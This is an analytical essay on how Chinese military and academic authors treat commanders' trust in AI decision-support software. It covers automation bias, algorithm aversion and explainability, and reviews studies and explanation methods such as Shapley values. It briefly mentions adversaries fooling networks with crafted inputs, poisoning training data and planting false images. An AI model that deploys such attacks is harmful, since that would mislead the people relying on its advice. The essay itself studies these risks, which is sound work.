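# Trust, explainability and automation bias in Chinese military writing on AI decision support

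## What the trust problem is and how to read Chinese military writing on it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, wants its commanders to plan and fight with the help of artificial intelligence. Part of this effort involves decision-support systems, which are software that assesses a situation or recommends options while a human makes the decision. Chinese officers, engineers and academics have written for years about whether commanders will trust the software's advice, can understand it, and will overrule it when it is wrong. They fear that commanders will reject good advice or follow bad advice, and reducing one risk can easily increase the other.

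### A recommendation and ten minutes

Suppose a brigade commander has to get his force across a river tonight. A staff system ranks several plans and puts the northern bridge first. He has ten minutes to decide, and a scout has just radioed that the bridge looks damaged. The commander can accept the recommendation, question it by asking what it is based on, or reject it and use the southern crossing.

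The scene is invented, but researchers in China are actively studying this kind of software. *作战方案智能推荐方法综述* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for recommending operational plans, from older scoring techniques to AI methods that search, reason or learn from data. *多人机协同的虚实融合舰载机航保作业电子沙盘决策系统*, an engineering paper on aircraft carriers, describes an electronic sand table on which several commanders correct the deck-handling plans that a machine recommends.

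Human-machine trust (人机信任) is a person's willingness to rely on a machine whose output that person cannot fully check. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of the American military from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its defined tasks. Trust in this sense is an attitude, and a person can accept a recommendation without it. For example, a commander with ten minutes left to decide may follow a system he distrusts because he has no other plan ready. A log of accepted recommendations is therefore a record of reliance but only weak evidence of trust.

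Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. If the software has timed river crossings well in repeated exercises, but its information about the bridge is two days old, a calibrated commander uses its timings and doubts its assessment of the bridge. According to Konaev and colleagues, people who trust a capable system too little leave it unused and lose time, while people who trust a limited or untested system too much over-rely on it. Chinese psychologists make the same distinction. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *迈向人机共生时代* ("Toward an era of human-machine symbiosis"), write of finding a balance between over-trust (过度信任) and insufficient trust (信任不足).

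Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), also from CSET, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The commander who sends his column to the northern bridge despite the scout's report makes an error of commission. If nobody looked for enemy artillery near the bridge because the software gave no warning of it, that would be an error of omission.

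Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. A commander who rejects the northern bridge because of the scout's report may be right. He shows aversion only if the advice would have served him better, and an observer can establish that only by knowing how well the commander and the machine each perform on such problems. In two experiments, researchers gave a replica of a real targeting system to 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report strong evidence of aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, and contrast this with the widespread fear of automation bias (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Chinese officers may behave differently.

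Explainability (可解释性) is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave an output. The Chinese word also covers "interpretability", which some English-language researchers treat as a separate property, so translations of the same Chinese sentence can differ. Wu, Liu and Leng (2025) apply the term to decision-making software from the user's perspective in *人机交互视角下智能决策可解释性研究进展*, a review from Wuhan University. An explainable system would show the commander that its information about the bridge came from a two-day-old image. A black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose reasoning is not, would show him only the ranking. If he then sets the recommendation aside, that is an override, which may be a good or bad decision.

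### Why the PLA wants the software

Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's name for the stage of military modernization built on AI, which follows mechanization and "informatization", the build-up of sensors, networks and data links. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) traces the interest in AI for command to 2016, when AlphaGo beat leading Go players and set off a debate inside the PLA. That year, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, called for AI in joint command. A 2017 national AI plan listed support for command decisions among AI's military uses. The priority has since risen. Guo (2026) notes in *国防支出首提“智能化”*, a Global Times report, that the military's spokesman at the 2026 session of the national legislature named intelligentization as a focus of defence spending for the first time.

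The usual argument for machine advice is speed. An article in PLA Daily (2021) gives the length of a combat decision cycle as about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and close to nothing in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. It concludes that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now look slow and dull. The last figure concerns drones that both find and strike a target, which is a far smaller decision than choosing between plans, so the series exaggerates how fast planning has become. But the belief that commanders are too slow on their own is widespread. Dong Jianmin, writing in another military newspaper and quoted in Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), argues that human brains and senses cannot absorb so much changing information, and that commanders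 who decide alone will decide too late.

The other argument concerns the commanders themselves. From 2015, Chinese military leaders, including Xi Jinping, complained that some commanders had "five incapables" (五个不会), meaning they could not judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Kania adds that a decade of harder training followed and that outsiders should not dismiss the progress, although PLA commentaries still say the problem is not fully solved.

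Together, these motives create the central problem in this literature. An officer who cannot judge a situation has the most to gain from a good recommendation but is also the least able to recognize a bad one. Shortening the time available gives him less time both to assess the situation and to question the machine.

### Who writes, and for whom

Foreign analysts often read this material in bulk. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), at the American research institute RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA, and CSET has also reviewed Chinese journal articles. Analysts who read in bulk can find themes that a single article cannot establish, but this approach groups very different writers together.

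PLA Daily (Jiefangjun Bao) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay the paper ran in January 2025, says that the paper's readers are mostly serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, and that its editors review articles for agreement with military and Party positions. Essays on future war appear on its Military Forum page, and many of their authors work at PLA academies. Iida cites writers from the National Defense University, the Academy of Military Science and the Army Infantry College, among others. An article there shows that the editors consider its argument fit for officers to read. When an argument is repeated, it also shows what the editors want officers to absorb. For example, a count in War on the Rocks finds that articles asserting the human commander's final authority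 rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

A single article never represents "the PLA view". *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf 2022), a short review in Frontiers in Big Data, gives a good example. In March 2021, PLA Daily printed two contributors side by side on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in war. Liang expected them to do nearly all the fighting, while Hong answered that humans must keep the "right to fire". PLA Daily declared no winner and told readers to keep working on the question. Metcalf infers that the PLA and the Party had not made up their minds, but the editors may also have staged the debate as a teaching device. Either way, an analyst who quoted only one of the contributors would mislead readers.

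Researchers at PLA academies also write for specialist journals, where the readers are other researchers. One example is *智能决策在军事体系工程的研究综述* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2025), a review of intelligent decision-making in military systems engineering, some of whose authors are from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university. The review calls such decision-making an important means of intelligentization. Work like this shows which problems military researchers consider open and which methods they know. It does not show that any unit owns the software, and its authority varies with the author. Wang, the review's first author, was a doctoral student born in 2000. Jiao, first author on the plan-recommendation review, was also a doctoral student, born in 1996. Neither speaks for the high command as a senior wargaming expert at the National Defense University might.

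Publication dates also mislead. The journal received the NUDT manuscript in May 2023 and published it in August 2025. It received the one on plan recommendation in October 2023 and published it in March 2026. The thinking in both papers is therefore more than two years older than the cover dates suggest, a long time in this field.

Defence-industry engineers write partly for customers. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) has supplied command systems for decades, and staff of its 28th Research Institute publish on military uses of large language models. In an interview that Kania cites, CETC's chief scientist, Lan Yushi, described command information systems as a "brain" that multiplies a force's effectiveness. People who build such systems know how they work better than essayists do, but they also have an interest in presenting commanders' doubts as a problem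 that the next version will fix.

Engineering papers offer the most exact numbers in this literature. The paper on the carrier sand table reports simulated deck operations in which commanders and machines planned together. Their aircraft paths were 2.77% shorter and 58.18% smoother than those from current machine-only methods, and passed through 76.25% fewer deck stations. Another carrier paper, *舰载机飞行计划的分层式人机协同决策方法*, adds feedback from a commander to a learning algorithm, along with a function that switches between the software and the human. In simulation, this method cut total completion time by 20.9% and waiting time by 31.2% on average compared with baseline algorithms. These figures measure the plans but don't show whether a commander knew when to correct the machine or how often his corrections made a good plan worse, which a study of trust would need to record.

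Civilian scholars fill some of that gap with better concepts. In *新型人机关系下的人机双向信任*, Xie and Zhou (2025), who work mainly at Beihang University in Beijing, propose a model of two-way trust in which the machine also estimates how far it can rely on the human. Wang and Liu, philosophers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, argue in *人机“信任”何以可能* ("How is 'trust' between humans and machines possible?") that so-called trust in AI is really reliance on expected performance, and that it easily becomes a false sense of security when people cannot see how the system works. These scholars write for fellow academics about people and machines in general. They can explain why a commander might go wrong, but they have not observed commanders making such mistakes.

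Ministry statements address foreign audiences. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that on 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, insisted on human primacy in military AI and human control over all relevant weapons. The text from China's Ministry of National Defense, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, shows that he was answering a question about Washington's demand that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of AI, and about American operations against Venezuela and Iran. He warned against letting AI influence decisions in war too much. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, outlined his government's proposals on military AI at a United Nations meeting and, according to Fudan University (2026), called the military use of AI an irreversible trend.

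Such statements show what Beijing is willing to declare, but little about how a brigade headquarters should handle a recommendation. Within weeks of Jiang's remarks, PLA Daily drew a different lesson from the same war. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* summarizes the newspaper's April commentary, which called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. The two positions are compatible, since an army can adopt software quickly and still require human approval, but a foreign reader who saw only the ministry's text would miss the urgency.

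### Reading what the authors leave out

Chinese military writing is hard to interpret even when the author and audience are known. Metcalf reports that the PLA has no public policy on the ethics of military AI, that it treats its specific plans for new technology as state secrets, and that policy recommendations are left to the Party. Authors therefore make their points indirectly. For example, a researcher will summarize Western scholars who worry about accountability instead of saying that the PLA should worry about it.

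Chinese military writing often uses the word "should", and much of its criticism appears in recommendations. In the Global Times report on the defence budget, the military expert Zhang Junshe says that the armed forces have basically completed mechanization and made important progress in informatization, but have only just begun intelligentization. He then says that China should therefore develop all three together, which the Party's Central Committee had already decided in October 2025. The recommendation is safe because it repeats Party policy, but saying that intelligentization has only just begun is a considerable admission about a programme that PLA writers have promoted since 2016. Some writing is openly critical, but this is safest where the leadership has already made the criticism, as with the "five incapables", and even that formula applies only to "some" commanders.

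A 2021 article on lethal autonomous weapons by Zhang and Yang of NUDT, one of Metcalf's examples, illustrates how much a reader can infer from a passage. Zhang and Yang, who had PLA funding, discuss the conflict between military need and collateral damage, and the gap in responsibility when no human makes the lethal decision. They conclude that the best weapon system at present combines humans and machines, because it keeps the safety and stability of human judgment. All their references are to publications from outside China.

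Taken literally, this is a survey of foreign literature. A reader who follows Metcalf will see PLA researchers raising a Chinese problem under foreign names. The citations may also have a simpler explanation, since much of the academic debate on autonomous weapons took place in English and a scholar anywhere would cite it. We can't tell from the footnotes which reading is right, but the same worry also appears in Chinese writing that doesn't attribute it to foreign sources. In 2019 specialists at the Academy of Military Science asked who would be accountable if an intelligent weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. In 2020 Wu and Qiao wrote in PLA Daily that designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would all have to share responsibility, and that responsibility spread so widely becomes diffuse.

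Three groups of authors raise the accountability problem in three publications, so it is reasonable to conclude that PLA researchers take it seriously and that editors allow it to be discussed. The passage does not establish a policy or show that field commanders share the worry. It is also about weapons, so applying it to a staff system that recommends a bridge requires further argument.

Metcalf goes beyond his evidence when he argues that the PLA's overriding problem is to gain the benefits of autonomous machines while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. He reports that none of his sources on AI ethics discussed the Party, and suggests that its role may go without saying. He may be right, but an army that answered to no party could also call for humans to stay in charge. His review rests on a handful of texts, which he translated himself, and he calls its conclusions preliminary.

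Gaps in Chinese military writing are the hardest thing to interpret, because they can result from secrecy, self-censorship or lack of experience. If a PLA brigade drove onto a damaged bridge on the advice of its software, the report would probably be secret, and no journal would print it. The absence of such cases from Chinese publications is therefore not evidence that commanders handle machine advice well.

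## Why Chinese authors expect commanders to reject machine advice

Chinese authors who doubt that people will rely on military AI mostly blame the software. They argue that a commander cannot see how the model reached its recommendation, that engineers had little combat data to train it on, and that no test can reproduce the war in which he will use it. He therefore cannot judge the advice and does not use the system. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study, collects the parts of this argument from Chinese journal articles published from 2020 to 2022, but does not attribute the whole argument to any one author.

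### From an opaque model to an unused one

Suppose a neural network had ranked the northern bridge first for the brigade commander at the river. Engineers build such a network by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. No single weight stands for "the bridge is intact", so even the engineers may be unable to tell him why the northern plan ranked first. The advice may still be good, but the commander cannot compare the reasons for it with what he knows, such as the scout's report of damage.

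A commander who doesn't understand how a system reaches its advice could judge it by its record. People rely on weather forecasts without understanding the models behind them because they can check past forecasts against the actual weather. Planning software for war builds up no such record in peacetime, and China's last war was with Vietnam in 1979. The network was trained on exercises and simulations, and the commander knows that exercises don't include real attacks, such as the shelling of bridges.

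The commander's remaining option is to rely on testing. If evaluators had run the software through thousands of river crossings and told him how often it failed, he could use that failure rate without understanding the network. But evaluators can only test situations they have thought of, and a competent enemy tries to create others.

When a system gives no reasons for its advice, has no track record and has not been convincingly tested, the commander relies on his own judgment. The argument requires all three gaps, because a model he could understand would help him even with little testing, as would a thoroughly tested model he could not understand.

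### What the CSET study found

Bresnick searched a March 2023 snapshot of China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals, for pairs of keywords in titles and abstracts. He read all 130 articles he found relevant to military AI, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defence links and one from a ministry. About two-thirds of the articles therefore have no known PLA author, although more than three-quarters appeared in publications run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

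For each article, Bresnick logged the authors' concerns and recommendations. He counted a recommendation as a sign of weakness in the PLA, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. This is a sensible way to read cautious authors, but it can overstate their doubts. For example, an engineer may recommend better test standards because that is their field.

Bresnick groups the concerns about trustworthiness under six headings. The table below adds the number of different articles he cites for each. He cites the articles as examples, so the numbers are minimums.

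| Concern | What the articles claim | Articles cited |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Machine learning is a black box, which holds the technology back, lowers trust and adds danger in nuclear command and early warning | 13 |
| Controllability | People may be unable to control AI fully, so its military use needs restrictions | 2 |
| Reliability | AI still has serious limits that complicate military use, and unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely | 5 |
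| Robustness and security | Neural networks are vulnerable to inputs that an enemy designs to fool them | 2 |
| Predictability | People cannot foresee what black-box systems will do, which raises the risk of accidents | 5 |
| Bias | Bias is a significant problem, especially in image recognition | 1 |

The table cites only 18 different articles, some of them under several headings. Explainability leads by a wide margin, but it may not be the main worry of Chinese defence experts in general, because Bresnick doesn't count how many of the 130 articles raise each concern.

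### Training on exercises

According to Bresnick's sources, some of the PLA's data exists but is hard to use. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy, writing about naval gunnery, complain that the navy keeps some records on paper and seldom digitizes them. They say this leads to errors and prevents other parts of the military from training their systems on the data. Another article faults the PLA for tracking its data so poorly that neither its own organizations nor its suppliers know what is available.

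Combat data is even scarcer. Li Bo-xia and three co-authors pointed out in 2022 that China had not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in war. Simulations are slow and expensive. Even a new war would be of limited help, because a network usually learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and Li and his co-authors doubt that anyone can label battle data reliably amid confusion and enemy deception. For example, if a column is lost on the way to a bridge, its headquarters may never learn whether the route was bad or the enemy was lucky.

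A network trained on few examples tends to do well on similar cases and badly on others, and a commander may not know which kind he faces.

Authors in Bresnick's sample propose remedies such as transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from a similar problem, and artificially enlarging small datasets. Engineers could also add human knowledge through knowledge graphs, which store facts and the relations between them in machine-readable form. Some authors would also bring in commercial data-processing firms.

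Some of these remedies would build more trust than others. Artificial data can make a model more accurate, but it repeats the assumptions of the exercises it came from, so a commander who distrusts those exercises has no reason to trust it. A knowledge graph could help him more, because he would recognize a rule that relates a bridge's load limit to the weight of his vehicles. One author in the sample, Zhang Guyue, doubts that data can give AI weapons combat experience. If Zhang is right, better data collection will never fully remove the commander's doubt.

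Chinese brigade commanders have not fought a war either, an objection Bresnick does not discuss. They trained in the same exercises that supplied the software's data. The shortage of combat data is therefore a reason to doubt both, and it favours the commander only if he adapts better to situations that are new to both. He may well do so, since he can draw on military history and on ordinary knowledge of how people behave under fire. But the argument from thin data depends on this advantage and offers no evidence for it.

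### Testing for a war nobody has seen

The authors in Bresnick's sample generally agree that testing is essential for people to trust intelligent systems, but they are much less confident that the PLA can do it well. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang argued in 2021 that future wars are too complex and uncertain for anyone to test autonomous weapons in every scenario, and that the tests may be dangerous. Other authors complain of high costs and missing standards. Xue Ying and Fang Chao, from Tsinghua University's Laboratory for High Technology, add that evaluators struggle to measure how intelligent a system is, and that people do not trust a system whose intelligence they cannot verify.

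Niu and Wang are right that no one can test every scenario, but this is also true of tanks and officers. Testing is useful if the tested scenarios resemble those that occur in war. If the planning software fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated crossings, a commander can reasonably expect it to fail in about 2% of crossings of that kind. He cannot use that figure to predict failures under a form of jamming that nobody simulated. A good test report would therefore describe the conditions it covered, so that he could see whether his crossing falls within them.

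Several authors want evaluators to test each component and then the combined system, because weapons depend on sensors, networks and data processing that can fail separately. Recommendations depend on such components too, so testing the planner alone is not enough. A planner that performs perfectly with fresh images may still choose the damaged bridge when the image is two days old.

### How few articles carry the argument

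Bresnick's most important claim for this subject is that Chinese observers "harbor deep concerns" that people will not trust recommendations they cannot explain. He cites only one article for this, a 2021 piece by Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang on AI in military communication networks. It is an odd source on the psychology of commanders, and its title refers to "zero trust", an approach to cybersecurity in which a network verifies every user and device instead of assuming that those inside it are safe.

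The other steps in the argument have almost as little support. Bresnick cites one article for the absence of war in four decades and one for the impossibility of testing every scenario. He cites none for his finding that Chinese scholars expect operators to lose trust in untrustworthy systems and use them less effectively or not at all. He cites three articles for the claim that poor explainability harms trustworthiness, but trustworthiness is a quality of the software, and evidence about it does not establish that users will distrust the software.

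His table has the same weakness. It contains 20 statements, and 12 of them rest on one article each. The article he uses most there, by Zeng Zilin (2020), supports five statements and appears in 13 of the study's endnotes. Judging by its title, the article is about how the American military is advancing its use of AI, the challenges it faces and the lessons to draw. Some of the Chinese worry about black boxes may therefore have started as a description of American worry. A reviewer of Bresnick's study raised a similar suspicion about a different claim, on cyberattacks that escalate into armed conflict, a subject Chinese analysts rarely discuss.

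American influence also appears outside the sample. Zhou (2020), in *Key Problems and Solutions*, treats data, security and credibility as problems that the military must solve before it can use AI widely. His references include programmes on explainable AI and on learning from fewer labelled examples, both run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Chinese researchers may still share the worry, since engineers often learn from foreign work because they have the same problem. But this influence makes the articles weaker evidence about Chinese commanders in particular.

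The articles also may not all be independent of one another. In *基于比较分析的人工智能技术创新路径研究*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2020) compare AI with nuclear and solar power and find it lacking in flexibility, explainability, robustness and security. Two of the four authors have the same names as Xue Ying and Fang Chao in Bresnick's sample. If they are the same people, two apparently separate warnings come from the same pair of researchers.

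The larger problem is that Bresnick's keywords paired artificial intelligence or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons, strategic stability and weapons, and did not include command or decision-making. Judging by their titles, 11 of the 18 articles behind his table are about AI weapons and their regulation or about nuclear weapons and strategic stability, and none of the titles mentions command decisions. An autonomous weapon that picks its own target raises different questions from software that ranks bridges for a human to choose from. A search for articles on command software might have found much stronger or much weaker support for the argument.

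Bresnick's selection also limits what he can conclude about the general mood. He chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so many doubts are to be expected in them. He does not claim that these authors influence the PLA, and he accepts that their view of the technology may not match reality. The study is good evidence that Chinese experts were able to publish such doubts in military and defence-industry journals between 2020 and 2022. Its only evidence on whether they expected commanders to reject machine advice is one article about communications and a summary of the scholars' views for which Bresnick cites no article.

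### Does distrust lead to disuse?

Most authors in the sample describe AI systems as unreliable, fragile and unstable, rather than complaining that officers will unfairly reject good advice. If they are right, a commander who leaves such a system switched off is showing calibrated trust, not algorithm aversion. Few of the concerns that Bresnick reports assume that the software is better than the commander.

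Opacity can also make people trust a machine too much. The philosophers Wang and Liu warn of this false sense of security and blame it partly on people projecting feelings onto the machine. In Bresnick's sample, Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, two PLA-affiliated authors, also worry about overreliance and automation bias. This makes sense, because a commander who cannot inspect the machine's reasoning cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Whether he accepts or rejects a recommendation then depends on other factors, such as how much time he has and whom his superiors will blame.

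Some experimental evidence supports the idea that opacity contributes to rejection. In the Israeli experiments whose abstract Schneier reprinted, features that explained the system's output reduced participants' aversion to it. Bresnick reports no comparable result from Chinese officers.

### After 2022

Bresnick's sample ends in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it includes almost none of the debate on large language models. Some of its descriptions of AI are now outdated. Several authors in the sample call AI "weak", meaning suited only to narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and say it cannot handle abstract concepts. A staff officer can now ask a language model why it recommended one bridge over another and get a fluent answer within seconds. The difficulty is then judging whether the answer is true and whether it reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

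Even in 2020 to 2022, opacity was only one of several reasons for doubt. One author in the sample warned that the owner of a network may not know whether an enemy has already broken into it. Others feared that an enemy would contaminate training data, or complained about poor sensors and fragile data links. Better explanations would not fix these faults. If an enemy has planted a false image that shows a damaged bridge as intact, a fully transparent system will still advise the commander to cross it, and its explanation will rest on the false image.

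Some later PLA-affiliated writing focuses instead on the risk that AI will become too capable. *人工智能在军事领域的应用综述* (Liao, Wang and Li, 2024) is a review by authors from a PLA unit in Korla, the Xinjiang Military District and the Army Engineering University. Its abstract lists decision support for commanders first among AI's main military uses. The review calls for active development now, but strict limits on "strong" AI as it approaches a "singularity". The abstract does not mention commanders who distrust weak AI. The civilian psychologists Xie and Zhou also ask how far a machine should trust its human partner.

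A cautious reading of these few works is that opacity remains a concern, that authors have added other concerns, and that some now expect opacity to cause blind acceptance. The works are too few to show that the PLA has stopped worrying about black boxes, and civilian researchers certainly haven't, since the Wuhan University review of explainable decision-making appeared in 2025. To show a real shift among military authors, someone would have to count their articles year by year, as War on the Rocks did for articles on the commander's final authority.

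## Methods for explaining a machine's recommendation

A request to explain a recommendation can mean several things, and engineers have a different technique for each. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers techniques for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Most of the Chinese combat software discussed below uses this method. Qing and colleagues observe that people are reluctant to trust such software, particularly when it acts against their expectations without explanation. The brigade commander at the river faces this problem because the software ranks the northern bridge first, but his scout has just reported damage there.

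### What the commander might ask

The officer might want to know which facts drove the ranking. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output, so a display could show him that the condition of the northern bridge counted most, followed by travel time and enemy artillery. He would see at once that the ranking depends on the bridge's condition, which his scout has put in doubt. But the scores don't show whether the information about the bridge is true or how old it is. The software also needs to record the source and date of every input, which takes careful bookkeeping but no advanced mathematics.

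The commander might also ask what would change the advice. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have produced a different output. For example, he might learn that the southern crossing would rank first if the northern bridge could not carry 40 tonnes. An algorithm finds such a case by altering the inputs until the ranking changes. This is useful to the commander because he can ask the scout whether the bridge looks able to carry that weight. However, many different changes can reverse a ranking, and the smallest may be useless or impossible, such as a narrower river. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a method that uses generative deep learning to create counterfactual situations, but the Chinese military papers below mostly use attribution and trees.

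The enemy's likely response is harder to explain, because some systems contain no forecast of it. Software that searches ahead simulates enemy moves, and engineers can show the commander the sequence of moves behind each plan. A network that learned by trial and error may only have learned which actions tend to succeed in which situations. Engineers can add a separate model that forecasts the enemy's intentions, but the recommendation may not have been based on that forecast.

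The system can also give a confidence estimate with its recommendation. An estimate of 80% is useful if about 80% of the crossings with that rating succeed. Engineers can check this in exercises, but only for the conditions in those exercises. The commander also needs to know what the figure refers to, since an 80% chance of getting across is different from an 80% chance that the northern plan is the best one.

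Decision trees, rules and knowledge graphs let an officer follow the reasoning behind a recommendation. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether a bridge can carry the heaviest vehicle, and each path through it ends in a recommendation. Engineers can write the tests themselves or fit a tree to the behaviour of a neural network. *基于知识推理的杀伤网智能设计方法*, a paper on designing "kill webs" that connect sensors, command posts and weapons, uses a structure similar to a knowledge graph to link missions to the capabilities they require and the equipment that provides them. Three sets of rules then match equipment to tasks, make pieces of equipment work together and coordinate the steps from finding a target to striking it. The paper's stated aim is to reduce reliance on human experience rather than to explain designs, but an officer could still trace a design back through the rules.

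Methods with readable reasoning depend on people to supply that reasoning. In *知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计*, a paper on simulated air combat, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that rule-based strategies depend heavily on expert knowledge and on the scenario, while learned strategies are hard to explain and generalize poorly. Jiao and colleagues similarly find that traditional methods of operational planning are easy to understand and have visible derivations, but rely too much on assumptions and expert judgment and suit static problems best. A headquarters that insists on fully readable advice can therefore already get it from older software, if it accepts these limits.

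### Shapley values

Several Chinese papers use attribution based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work fairly among the people who did it. Duan's (2024) seminar slides, *DNN中的理论可解释性*, give the example of three workers who would earn 8, 4 and 2 alone but 30 together. Each worker's share of the 30 is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the three could join. In a model, the inputs replace the workers and the output replaces the earnings.

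For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in output from adding input i. The fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

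Suppose a model scores a plan using two inputs, threat and fuel. The score is 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with threat alone, 0.3 with fuel alone and 0.8 with both.

| Order of inputs | Threat adds | Fuel adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, then fuel | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Fuel, then threat | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the whole difference between the score with both inputs and the score with neither. The method's main attraction is that it leaves no part of this difference unexplained. But the values don't show how much of it comes from the inputs acting together. Threat alone adds 0.3 and fuel alone adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 arises only when the model has both, and the formula splits this part equally between them. A commander who reads "fuel 0.2" will not learn that half of it depends on the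 threat.

He will also want to know why the northern plan ranks above the southern one, and scores for the northern plan alone don't show this. If threat adds 0.4 to the northern plan and 0.35 to the southern plan, threat accounts for only 0.05 of the gap between them, even if it looks large on the northern plan's chart.

The calculation requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. A model with 16 inputs has 65,536 possible groups of inputs, so engineers usually estimate the values from a sample. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so engineers also have to choose a value to replace an omitted input such as fuel. They often insert an average, but a different substitute can produce different scores.

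Researchers at NUDT also use the method. *基于优化XGBoost的无人机集群作战效能评估及分析* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to assess how effective a drone swarm is in combat.

### Explaining drones to a pilot

A more ambitious Chinese example concerns drones that fight alongside a crewed aircraft. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to help the pilot understand why the drones act as they do. Four of its five authors are at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, a civilian university with defence ties. The fifth works at the Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering in Xianyang, which is also one of the addresses given for the first author of the NUDT paper on drone swarms. Other researchers at Northwestern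 Polytechnical work with the Chengdu aircraft design institute of the state-owned manufacturer AVIC. Among them are Lian, Li and colleagues (2025), who also complain in *基于时空信息融合的多机协同空战决策方法* that current air-combat software hardly reveals the reasons for its decisions.

Xiong and colleagues start with the drone's flight path and use a dynamic Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities and carries its estimates forward from one moment to the next. Such a network can estimate what a drone is trying to do from observations such as its speed. The paper describes ten manoeuvres by how speed, heading, rate of turn, height and rate of climb change. In level flight all five stay constant. In a climb the speed falls, the height increases and the heading stays the same. A barrel roll, a loop and a combat turn have the same entries for heading and height and differ only in speed, so one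 bad speed reading could make the network mistake one for another. Carrying estimates forward reduces this risk because the network also takes earlier readings into account.

The network uses these estimates to pick out the key decision points in a section of the flight path. In an earlier paper, *基于可解释性强化学习的空战机动决策方法* (2024), an overlapping team of Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a dynamic Bayesian network to recognize the intention behind a manoeuvre and also calculated how important each decision was. Concentrating on key points saves computation and spares the pilot an explanation of every small correction to the drone's course.

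At each key point, Xiong and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the inputs to the drone's control network. These values might show, for example, that a sharp left turn depended mainly on the distance to an enemy missile. They then rebuild the set of inputs, presumably by keeping those with high Shapley values, and train the control network on the new set.

Xiong and colleagues tested their explanations with ablation simulations, removing inputs and watching how the software's behaviour changed. If performance collapses without a high-scoring input and barely changes without a low-scoring one, the scores probably reflect what the network uses. They report that the simulations confirmed their explanations, and that the rebuilt model kept its original performance while becoming much more interpretable and trustworthy. Their abstract has no figures to support these claims, such as win rates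 before and after the rebuild or the number of inputs removed, and no mention of pilots in the tests.

The design is sensible, but its two parts explain different things. The Bayesian network interprets a drone's behaviour from outside, much as an enemy pilot would, so "intention" is a label for a flight pattern and may not match anything inside the control network. The Shapley values describe the control network itself. Rebuilding the inputs is also risky, because a warning that matters only in rare emergencies could score low at most decision points, and a simulation without such emergencies would show no harm from removing it.

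### Wargames and behaviour trees

*An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to the brigade commander's. It presents WarGraph, a model that predicts which side will win a wargame and identifies the moments that mattered most. The study used replays of 108 land battles played on the "Miaosuan Zhisheng" (庙算·智胜) wargame platform in 2021. Four of the five authors are at Chongqing University, and the fifth is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which funded the work.

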